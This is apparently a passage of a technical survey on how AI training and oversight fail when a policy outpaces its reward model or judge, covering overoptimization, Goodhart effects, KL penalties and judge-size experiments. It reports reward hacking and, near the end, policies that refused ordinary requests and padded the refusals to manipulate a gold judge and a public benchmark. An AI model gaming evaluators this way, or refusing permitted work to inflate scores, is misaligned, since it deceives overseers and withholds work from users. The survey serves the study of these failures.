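# Safety architectures when one component improves much faster than the others

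## How safety designs pair components, and what it means for one to outpace another

Many methods for training and controlling AI systems pair a component that produces something, such as an answer, a program or a series of actions on a computer, with another that assesses it. This lets developers shape behaviour that they cannot write down as a rule and have no time to inspect by hand, but only as long as the assessor is good enough. The two components rarely improve at the same speed, and a pairing that worked when they were about equally capable can go wrong once one becomes more capable than the other.

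The policy is the component that produces the output. The term comes from reinforcement learning (training by reward). For a language model, the policy is the probability it gives to each possible response to a prompt. An evaluator is anything whose verdict on that output serves as a reward, a filter or an alarm. A reward model is an evaluator that developers train on comparisons between pairs of answers, and it returns a number. A judge is a language model, or a person, that reads an answer and gives a verdict, often just "correct" or "incorrect". Unit tests for a program and the answer key for a mathematics problem are also evaluators, though they are not models. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) treat all of these evaluators as scores that stand in for what the developers want but capture only part of it.

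A critic can help a judge by arguing what is wrong with an answer before the judge decides, and debaters can help by arguing against each other in front of it. A monitor watches an agent's actions or written reasoning and flags misbehaviour, and its verdict need not feed back into training. Weak supervisors are smaller models whose labels a larger student learns from. One model can hold two of these roles. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) train a single policy both to solve problems and to criticise the solutions, in front of a weaker judge.

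### From a verdict to a training signal

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) breaks the usual training loop into four steps, repeated for each problem. First, the policy draws a group of answers to a mathematics problem, say four. Second, the evaluator scores them, say 1, 1, 1 and 0. Third, the training algorithm subtracts the group's mean (0.75) from each score and divides by the standard deviation (about 0.43), which gives each accepted answer an "advantage" of +0.58 and the rejected one −1.73. Fourth, an update to the policy's weights makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

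No step in this loop checks whether an answer is correct, so the update would be the same even if the judge had rejected the only correct answer. Developers can reduce the randomness in the judge's verdict by averaging several samples. Kenton and colleagues sample the judge eight times, so an answer that gets six of the eight votes receives a reward of 0.75. Averaging does not correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

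Here is what can follow. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, and the policy is right 70% of the time. The average reward is

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.69.

Training continues and nobody touches the judge. The policy drifts until it is right only 60% of the time, but its wrong answers are now of a kind that this judge accepts 90% of the time. The average reward is now

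0.9 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.90.

Accuracy has dropped by ten points while the reward has risen from 0.69 to 0.90, so someone who watches only the reward would wrongly conclude that training is going well. The judge is also no longer useful as a filter. At the start, 91% of the answers it accepted were correct (0.63 out of 0.69). After the drift, 60% are correct, which is no better than not filtering.

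Training would push the policy there because the 20% figure is an average, and the judge can accept some wrong answers far more often than others. Suppose a small share of the early wrong answers are polished ones that the judge accepts 95% of the time, more often than it accepts correct answers. The judge would still look decent in an audit. But those polished answers earn the highest expected reward of anything the policy can write, so training reinforces them more than any other answers, including correct ones.

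Rad and colleagues use J for the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones. In the example, J falls from 0.7 to 0. In the simplest version of their model, which has one kind of good answer and one kind of bad, accuracy rises when J is above zero, stays constant at zero, and falls when J is negative. Noise in the verdicts slows learning but doesn't change the end result. The example contradicts this simple model, because accuracy falls even though J never drops below zero. The model leaves out differences among wrong answers, which cause the entire drop in accuracy.

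*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty evaluators and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. In one study, a policy trained with rewards flipped on 40% of the questions still scored 72% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76% with clean rewards. In another, on arithmetic tasks, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when the evaluator wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python". A policy can learn to exploit a consistent error like this one, but not a random one. Random errors can still ruin training, however, and a different model collapsed with 30% of the rewards flipped.

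### What counts as failure

In the judge example, the policy is trained on a proxy score, which rises while the gold score, a trusted reference used only for checking, falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, named this overoptimization and measured how the gold score first rises and then falls. Researchers now take the effect as given. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), for example, examines how far optimization can safely go. An inflated proxy does not always do harm, though. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained on leaky unit tests that gained about eight points of training reward while its accuracy on held-out problems hardly changed.

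Learning can also stop when every answer in a group gets the same score, because every advantage is then zero. An evaluator that accepts everything or rejects everything has this effect. It happens even with a perfect evaluator if the problem is far too easy or far too hard for the policy. Rad and colleagues point out that if a policy never produces a correct answer, the update has nothing to amplify. So learning can stall when either the policy or the evaluator is ahead, whereas overoptimization mostly happens when the policy gets ahead of the evaluator.

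Failures of a monitor or a filter are harder to notice, because bad behaviour gets through without changing any score. Detecting them requires an independent source of truth, which is why Kenton and colleagues work on mathematics. They define reward hacking as a fall in the Matthews correlation coefficient between the judge's verdicts and the real correctness of the answers. This coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and counts both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers. In the judge example it falls from 0.69 to exactly zero, while the judge still accepts 90% of correct answers. Testing the judge once, before training, would not have revealed the problem. Yet almost all the published error rates that Gupta and Joshi collected were measured on a fixed set of outputs, whereas training changes the outputs.

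### Where the gap comes from

The most familiar way for one component to outpace another is through training, when the policy keeps updating against a frozen evaluator. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the judge gets about 67% of the validation problems right when it attempts them itself. The policy starts slightly below that and soon passes it. Training makes the policy better at mathematics, but it also searches for answers that this particular judge scores highly, and the two effects are easy to confuse.

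To say how far training has moved a policy, researchers use the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For a trained policy q and a starting policy p it is

KL(q ‖ p) = the average, over answers y drawn from q, of log( q(y) / p(y) ).

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as q puts more weight on answers to which p gave low probability. If p splits evenly between two answers and q splits them 90 to 10, the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37 nats with natural logarithms. Developers often subtract a multiple of this number from the reward to keep the policy near a starting point where they have some reason to trust the evaluator. This constraint is crude because, as Gao and colleagues note, a very small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence. They also note that different training methods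 increase the divergence at such different rates that it cannot be used to compare them.

A gap can also open without any training against the evaluator, when someone plugs in a better model. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models check one another's solutions. On mathematics, the 72-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, a small and fairly weak model, but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B is less than half the checker's size but a generation newer, so parameter count is a poor guide to which model is ahead. Weak models tend to contradict themselves, which is easy to spot. When a strong model makes an early mistake, the rest of the solution often follows logically from it, so the error is harder to detect. A stronger model also makes fewer mistakes, so the number that slip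 through need not rise, but the checker catches a much smaller share of them.

Systems can also use extra computation at the moment of use. The simplest method is best-of-n, which draws n answers, scores them all with the evaluator, and keeps the top one. No weights change, but the result behaves like a different policy, one that more often returns answers the evaluator scores highly. Suppose one answer in a hundred is a wrong one that the evaluator rates above everything else. A single draw returns such an answer 1% of the time, while best-of-100 returns one 63% of the time (1 − 0.99^100).

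Papers commonly give the KL divergence between best-of-n and the original policy as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.6 nats for n = 100. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this is only an upper bound. For example, if the original policy has two equally likely outputs, the true value never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69 nats) however large n is, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to exact for long answers, where the same text almost never comes up twice, provided n is not too large.

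Extra computation can also go to the evaluator, for example by running a judge eight times to collect eight votes. In all three cases, the gap is between two components on a particular task, and a change in either component can change the gap.

### Why the evaluator is usually the older model

The ideal judge for a new model would be at least as capable as the model itself, but such a judge may not exist while the model is still in training. Kenton and colleagues expect developers to use the previous generation of models to judge the next. They expect human judges to face the same problem, because people may be unable to assess the work of a system even slightly better than themselves.

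Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single capability index, which can be used to estimate how quickly a frozen judge falls behind newer models. In its September 2026 data, the best available score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models (trained to work through a problem at length before answering) came out. The earlier trend, for models without that training, was 6 points a year. The original GPT-4 of March 2023 and GPT-4.5 of February 2025 are about 11 points apart, so if a lab froze its judge for a year at the present pace, the gap between the judge and the best available model would grow by more than the difference between those two models. The index measures general ability, while a judge needs one particular ability, so these figures show how fast the gap grows but not how it affects any given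 pairing.

### Putting a number on the gap

Where the two sides compete, one can use Elo ratings, which come from chess. The chance that a player wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((opponent − own)/400)),

where "opponent" and "own" are the two ratings. Equal ratings give 50%. An overseer that is 100 points behind wins 36% of the time, one that is 200 behind wins 24%, and one that is 400 behind wins 9%. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) applies such ratings to overseers and the systems they oversee. It keeps a model's general rating apart from its rating in the oversight game, because general ability can turn into skill at that game at different rates for the two sides. A model with a 200-point lead in general may have a much smaller lead, or a larger one, at getting something past its overseer.

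Elo is no help when the weaker side only supplies labels and there is no game to win. For that case Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the performance gap recovered:

(student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor).

The ceiling is the score the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 70%, the student has recovered half the gap, a value of 0.5. A value of 1 means training on the supervisor's weak labels worked as well as training on correct ones, and 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor.

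The ratio doesn't show the absolute size of a gain. Recovering half of a four-point gap adds only two points. The floor also varies between papers, with Burns and colleagues using the weak supervisor and Kenton and colleagues using a policy trained without debate. Computing the ceiling requires correct labels, so the ratio is available only for tasks where someone already knows the answers. Burns and colleagues use these labels in their experiment but expect that nobody will have them for work that people cannot evaluate.

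## A policy trained against a frozen reward model

In the simplest of these pairings, only the policy improves. Developers train a reward model once, freeze it, and then train a policy to score highly on it. This is the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward model learns from comparisons that people make.

Training adjusts the reward model's scores, r, until

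P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

fits the recorded choices as well as possible. An answer that is one point ahead should win 73% of the time, and one that is two points ahead should win 88%. Only differences between scores matter, so researchers can put zero wherever they like.

### The gold-and-proxy method

To find the point at which training stops helping, researchers have to measure true quality at many stages, and human ratings are too expensive for that. Gao and colleagues used a second, larger reward model in place of people. Their 2022 experiments used models that are tiny by today's standards, so the exact numbers are mostly of historical interest, but the method and the shape of the curves are still the baseline for later work.

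The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early project to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. A policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the answer with the higher gold score counted as preferred. This produced 100,000 synthetic comparisons. The researchers set aside 10% for testing and trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded the proxy and gold scores as the policy moved away from its starting point. They set zero at the starting policy's average and scaled the gold score so that one unit is one standard deviation.

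Researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the size difference imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture. The setup is an incomplete imitation because it measures how far the proxy departs from the gold model, but not how far people's choices depart from what they actually want. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models may resemble one another too closely for the results to carry over to human labels.

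One of their examples uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and a small proxy with 12 million parameters. With ten samples, the answer with the highest proxy score (0.23) was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With a hundred samples, the top answer was a rambling sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, and the gold score rose to 0.55. Scores on single questions fluctuate like this, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

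### Two laws for the rise and fall

The laws are easiest to write in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score R follows

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly it bends back down. Both coefficients differ between proxies and between the two laws.

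The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). After the peak, the gold score falls back to its starting level at twice the peak distance under best-of-n and at about 2.7 times the peak distance under reinforcement learning.

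With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. By the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, reaching that divergence takes about 1,400 samples. With 60,000 samples, the divergence is 10 nats and the gold score falls to 1.16. So a developer who drew forty times too many samples would waste a lot of computation but lose less than a tenth of the gain.

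A better reward model with β = 0.1 would move the peak to d = 5 and double its height to 2.5. But d = 5 means 25 nats, which by the same formula would take about 200 billion samples. Nobody would draw that many, so in practice more samples would always help with this reward model. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* makes the general point that best-of-n is suitable only for small amounts of optimization, because its divergence grows with the logarithm of n.

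Nothing comparable slows reinforcement learning. When Gao and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The peak is also much more sensitive to the quality of the reward model than it is with best-of-n. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the reinforcement learning peak is at d = 2.7. Cutting β to 0.4 moves it 65% further, to d = 4.5, but moves the best-of-n peak by only 25%.

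The evidence for the best-of-n law is unusually good. The researchers chose its form from data on up to 1,000 samples, about 6 nats, and it then predicted results well for up to 60,000 samples. They chose the reinforcement-learning law by trying several forms and keeping the one that fitted and extrapolated best. This law cannot be right near the starting point, because its slope there is infinite. They found no satisfactory law for the proxy scores.

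Reinforcement learning needs far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. Plotting the gold score against the proxy score instead of d makes the two methods look much more alike, though reinforcement learning reaches a somewhat higher gold peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found the same rise and fall in direct preference optimization and two related methods, which train the policy directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

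### What a better reward model buys

With the amount of data held constant, each doubling of the proxy reward model's size lowered β by about the same amount. In the reinforcement-learning law, α could stay the same for every proxy size, so size affected only β. In the best-of-n law, both coefficients changed with size. These trends were regular enough for Gao and colleagues to predict the peak gold score for a reward model of a given size.

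More data also raised the gold scores and reduced overoptimization, but the coefficients did not follow as clear a trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not help, but using four times as many comparisons helped considerably, so the models were limited by too little information rather than too little training. Above this threshold, larger reward models generally improved faster as data was added.

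### A KL penalty as early stopping

The usual protection against overoptimization is the penalty on KL divergence. Gao and colleagues tried penalties of several strengths and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A strong penalty made the policy settle close to its start, with the same gold score that an unpenalized policy had at that distance, so the effect was like stopping training early. At equal distance, the penalized policies had higher proxy scores but no higher gold scores. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

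Stopping early can still make a large difference. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compares two policies trained on the same kind of ordinary proxy. The policy trained with the penalty ended 9.2 nats from its start and had a win rate of 40.2%, while the one trained without it ended 192.6 nats away and had a win rate of 7.2%. These results cover only the end of training, and the unpenalized policy may well have performed better earlier.

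A KL constraint was still the most popular constraint in RLHF in 2026, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a last-resort hedge because it restrains the policy, which limits the damage a faulty reward model can do, but does not fix the reward model. Some large training runs now omit the KL penalty. In one example from that paper, a model was trained to reason using rewards from fixed rules, which probably leave less room for this kind of error than a learned reward model does.

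### Do larger policies overoptimize sooner?

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and saw no sign that the larger one found the reward model's weaknesses faster, although one would expect a more capable policy to do so. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same, so the larger policy had not exploited the reward model any more than the smaller one. After the same number of steps, the larger policy's divergence was slightly lower.

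The results were similar with two reward models of different sizes. The smaller had 12 million parameters, so the two policies were 100 and 500 times its size. The larger had 3 billion, so one policy was less than half its size and the other was twice its size. The researchers suggest that a larger policy may simply be better at imitating the human demonstrations it started from, without putting more optimization pressure on the reward model.

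Still, two policy sizes, only a factor of five apart, are very little evidence. They cannot distinguish a flat line from a slow trend, or from a threshold somewhere above 6 billion parameters. Both policies also came from one model family, and the prompts from a single source. Gao and colleagues call for a more careful study of policy size, and say that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately and that their laws may not hold for models that can.

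Later results are mixed. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained policies of 9 to 200 billion parameters against a fixed 32-billion-parameter reward model. The average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest. This agrees with the finding that larger policies gain less, but it doesn't show whether they overoptimize more. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses that question more directly, though with a weak language model in place of a reward model. As training went on, the policies met more of the scoring criteria according to the weak model, but a panel of stronger models rejected a growing share of these new successes. That share grew at a comparable rate in policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters and in a smaller one.

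The clearest evidence on the other side comes from an older study that used simulations rather than language models. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine faulty reward functions for tasks such as traffic control and a video game, and varied the size of the policy by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. In five of the nine cases, more capable policies ended up with a lower true reward, and in four of those the drop was sudden. In one case, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small policies let a car merge onto the highway, but larger ones stopped it on the ramp permanently so that the many cars already on the highway could keep moving fast.

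Whether larger policies peak earlier may depend on whether one measures in training steps or KL divergence. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used a frozen language-model judge that reasons before its verdict. Their 8-billion-parameter policy peaked near step 130, and their 4-billion-parameter policy peaked near step 320. Both could still have peaked at the same divergence if larger policies cover the same distance in fewer steps, although they did not in Gao and colleagues' runs. The number of steps matters more to a developer deciding when to stop training.

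### Why the gold score falls

Goodhart's law, an adage from economics, holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. It can come about in several ways. In the simplest, regressional Goodhart, the proxy score equals the gold score X plus independent random noise Z. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then partly selects good answers and partly selects lucky noise. If X and Z both follow normal distributions, the expected gold score of an answer with proxy score s is

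E[X | proxy = s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

Suppose both averages are zero, the gold scores have a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.25. The fraction at the end is then 0.8. An answer with a proxy score of 2 has an expected gold score of 1.6, and one with a proxy score of 4 has an expected gold score of 3.2. The shortfall doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, but the expected gold score keeps rising. More noise slows the rise but cannot reverse it, because variances are positive and so the fraction is too. Gao and colleagues measured a fall in the gold score, so this kind of noise alone cannot explain their result.

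One possible cause is heavy-tailed error, whose probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the error gets larger. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso studied this case in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). When errors are heavy-tailed, the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from huge errors. If one accepts only answers above a threshold proxy score and keeps raising the threshold, the expected true score falls back to that of the starting policy. If the errors are light-tailed and independent, the expected true score can keep growing without limit.

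A KL penalty gives little protection against heavy-tailed errors in the reward model. Suppose the starting policy writes a certain worthless answer once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a score of 10,000. A policy that writes it once in a thousand times gains about 10 points of average reward, with a KL divergence from the starting policy of only 0.006 nats. Kwa and colleagues proved that when the errors are heavy-tailed, there are always policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence.

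They also examined two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed, so heavy tails are probably not the usual problem. Independent noise of any kind also can't push best-of-n below its starting level. A better answer is always at least as likely to be picked as a worse one, so on average the choice can't be worse than a random draw. Yet both of Gao and colleagues' laws eventually fall below zero.

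The remaining errors depend on the answer itself. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization produces answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model would learn to favour length, and the policy would then write answers so long that extra length no longer improved them. On this reading, α reflects the steady loss to noise, while β reflects how badly the reward model does on unfamiliar answers. This would explain why β shrinks in larger reward models, but it is an interpretation of the curves that the researchers did not test separately.

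### How much optimization a set of comparisons can support

If unfamiliar answers are the problem, more comparisons should postpone the fall. Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how much. In September 2026 Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. With M comparisons and a divergence budget of K nats, the best achievable gain over the starting policy grows like

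√min(log M, K).

The argument treats optimization as picking the best of N random answers. If the gold scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best answer exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log N). Picking the best of N uses about log N nats, so K nats allow a choice among roughly e^K answers, and the gain is at most σ√(2K). The best-of-n law has the same square-root rise at the start, where R is close to αd.

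The number of comparisons also limits the gain. M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers and give no information about the rest. However large the budget, the policy can make an informed choice only among those 2M, so the gain cannot exceed about σ√(2 log 2M). The full version of this limit also includes the share of answers relevant to a given prompt, which reduces the effective number of comparisons. The lower of the two limits applies. Comparing every pair in a small set of answers provably gets within a constant factor of these limits.

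The usable budget is therefore about log M. A smaller K leaves some of the data unused, and a larger K adds divergence that there are too few comparisons to guide. Developers have to square the number of comparisons to double the usable budget. A thousand comparisons support about 6.9 nats, and a million support about 13.8. That increase raises the gain by only 41%, because the gain grows with the square root of the budget, so doubling the gain achieved with a thousand comparisons would take a trillion.

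The policy can double its divergence much more easily. If divergence grows with the square of the number of training steps, as in Gao and colleagues' unpenalized runs, 41% more training is enough. Training ten times as long would multiply divergence by a hundred, and no dataset could grow enough to match that. This comparison overstates the danger somewhat, because much of the divergence in reinforcement learning comes from changes that affect neither score. Even so, the number of comparisons has to grow exponentially with the divergence budget, while the training time needed to reach that budget grows more slowly than the budget does.

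To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached with best-of-n, for n up to 8,192. With noise-free labels, the square-root law accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 72% to 80% for a law in which the gain grows with √M. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noise-free ones, the square-root law still accounted for about 95% to 96%.

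The data clearly rule out fast growth but leave its exact form less certain. For the smallest proxy, the researchers' tests could not distinguish the fit of log M from that of its square root. With noise-free labels, the square root fitted significantly better for the larger proxies. The range runs from 600 to 300,000, which is slightly less than 600 squared, so the experiments cover only about one doubling of the usable budget. The fitted curves also had a free starting level, so they test the shape of the growth more than its size.

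The law does not give developers an exact budget either. The proven upper limit depends on log M, while the guaranteed gain depends on about half of that, so 300,000 comparisons might support roughly 6 to 13 nats, even if every answer is relevant to every prompt. The law also describes only the best achievable gain, so developers still need the earlier laws to estimate how steeply the gold score drops when a policy goes too far.

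Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a method that reweights existing samples to approximate the result of training with a KL penalty, but they did not train any policies. Their proof also assumes that someone chose all the comparisons in advance, without knowing which answers were good. It therefore does not cover a reward model that developers keep retraining on the policy's latest answers.

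## Language-model judges and policies of different sizes

Unlike a reward model, a language-model judge can reason through an answer before judging it. Developers can help the judge keep pace with an improving policy by making it larger or having it reason more. In experiments published in 2026, larger judges usually helped. The results for reasoning are harder to interpret because they depend heavily on what is used to check the policies afterwards.

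### Training a story writer against a judge

In October 2026 Raychev and colleagues tested both approaches on creative writing, where no answer key exists. All their models came from Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models. They first trained a gold judge of 32 billion parameters on 21,000 pairs of stories that Reddit users had written for the same prompt. The judge was trained to pick the story with more votes, and it did so for 79% of the pairs held back for testing.

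The researchers then used the gold judge's verdicts on about 22,000 pairs of human-written stories to train the judges under study, which had between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. They trained answer-only judges, which output just "A" or "B", to imitate those verdicts. They trained reasoning judges, which write out their thinking before giving a verdict, by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each verdict that matched the gold judge's.

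The experiment trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against these frozen judges. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts. The judge compared each pair twice, once in each order, in case the order affected its verdict. If the verdicts disagreed, the training program dropped the pair. An update then made the preferred stories more likely relative to the rejected ones, and the next step began with new stories from the updated policy.

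The update is an online version of direct preference optimization. For a preferred story w and a rejected story l, it uses the margin

m = log( p(w) / p₀(w) ) − log( p(l) / p₀(l) ),

where p is the policy's probability of writing a story and p₀ is the probability under a frozen reference model. Training reduces the loss log(1 + exp(−βm)), which shrinks as m grows. The constant β was usually 0.02. Every ten steps, the researchers saved a sample of the policy's stories, and they later turned the gold judge's comparisons of these samples into Elo ratings.

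### Accuracy on fixed data and usefulness in training

On the fixed set of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the answer-only judges did, at every size. But when Raychev and colleagues used both kinds of judge to train policies in eight settings, matching policy size and judge size within each, the answer-only judge produced the policy with the higher peak gold rating in seven. The exception was the setting with the smallest policy, which had 0.6 billion parameters. Across all eight settings, the policies trained with answer-only judges led by an average of 126 points, enough to win about 67% of comparisons.

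When the researchers resampled the recorded comparisons, five of the eight leads stayed clearly above zero. Resampling does not account for random variation between training runs, because each setting had only one run per kind of judge.

Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more after their peaks, an average of 130 points compared with 60. In one run where the policy and judge each had 4 billion parameters, the reasoning judge's rating of the policy kept rising between steps 320 and 460, while the gold judge's rating fell from 803 to 502. With a gap that large, the gold judge would prefer the earlier stories about 85% of the time.

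These comparisons change two things at once because the two kinds of judge also learned by different methods. A smaller experiment avoids that problem. The researchers saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points during its training and used each version to train a policy. The judge was 79.2% accurate after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy.

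An accuracy test on fixed stories can miss this, because training changes what the judge has to compare. Some mistakes also affect training more than others. Reversing one verdict changes the gradient of the loss by β∇m, where ∇m is the gradient of the margin with respect to the weights. Its size is large for some pairs and tiny for others, so two judges with the same accuracy can move a policy's weights in different directions. Raychev and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation but did not measure it.

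A useful judge must also give different scores to the policy's different answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that reward variance correlated strongly with how much the reward rose in training, while accuracy alone sometimes did not. For the same reason, *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures a judge's accuracy separately from how often it gives every answer in a group the same reward.

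A highly accurate judge can still be exploited. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found that a judge's accuracy was a worse-than-chance predictor of exploitation. Policies exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three.

### Larger judges

Using a larger judge helped more reliably than using one that reasons. Raychev and colleagues kept the policy at 4 billion parameters and averaged the five best gold ratings from each run. Answer-only judges of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters led to averages of 1,467, 1,513 and 1,630, so the policy still benefited when the judge was more than three times its size. Results improved less steadily with reasoning judges, and the one with 8 billion parameters led to a slightly higher average (1,488) than the one with 14 billion (1,437).

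The researchers also swapped the sizes of the two components, and the better arrangement depended on the kind of judge. With answer-only judges, an 8-billion-parameter policy and a 4-billion-parameter judge reached 1,645, compared with 1,513 for a 4-billion-parameter policy and an 8-billion-parameter judge. With reasoning judges, the smaller policy with the larger judge did better, by 1,488 to 1,402.

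The gold judge that produced all these ratings may not be neutral, because it is itself an answer-only Qwen3 model. Raychev and colleagues suggest that trained judges may fall back on the preferences of their original models when rating unfamiliar stories. If the gold judge and the answer-only judges share those preferences, some of the answer-only lead merely reflects that similarity.

As a check, the researchers had a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories from the policies' best points. It preferred the answer-only judge's policy in 42 pairs, close to the 40 expected by chance. It preferred that policy in 17 of the 40 pairs with 4-billion-parameter judges and 25 of the 40 with 14-billion-parameter judges. Eighty comparisons are too few to rule out a real advantage, and this model also comes from the Qwen3 family.

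Another reason for doubt is that when the policy and the answer-only judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the policy's stories at its peak began with the same line. The experiment supports the claim that answer-only judges were better at raising this gold judge's ratings, but it does not show that they produced better writers.

### Reasoning judges and manipulated scores

Seven months earlier, Liu, Yu and colleagues had found the opposite ranking in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored responses to general instructions on a scale from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 of these scored responses. They then used these judges to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps.

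The answer-only judges all failed. Most policies reached the top score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their gold scores rose and then collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse and raised the peak gold score, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the collapse of a 4-billion-parameter policy. Adding a KL penalty did not prevent it either, at any of four strengths.

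With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold scores kept climbing, most steeply after 700 to 1,000 steps. The researchers read the outputs and found that the policies had learned to manipulate the gold judge. Consistently across 100 outputs, a policy built on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, refused ordinary requests, such as one for an essay on good habits, and added text that made the refusal look correct. The gold judge's instructions already included warnings about such tricks, and strengthening the warnings did not help.

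The trick also worked on a public benchmark, Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, between Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and OpenAI's o3 (92.4%), and 39.1% on harder prompts. A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compares pairs of responses, also relied on manipulation. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%.

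These results did not reflect real writing quality, since the policy scored well by refusing to write essays. The policies built on the other two models scored lower on the benchmark, so not every run finds a trick that works this widely.

### Why the two studies disagree about reasoning

The studies agree about size, since larger judges generally helped in both. They also agree that a judge's performance on fixed data is a poor guide to what happens in training. Liu and colleagues measured how closely each judge's scores matched the gold judge's, with 100 meaning perfect agreement:

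| Judge | Agreement | Policies' gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only, 14 billion | 87.8 | Collapsed |
| Answer-only, 14 billion, with scoring criteria from the gold judge | 89.7 | Collapsed |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Collapsed |
| Reasoning, 4 billion, also trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose, through manipulation |
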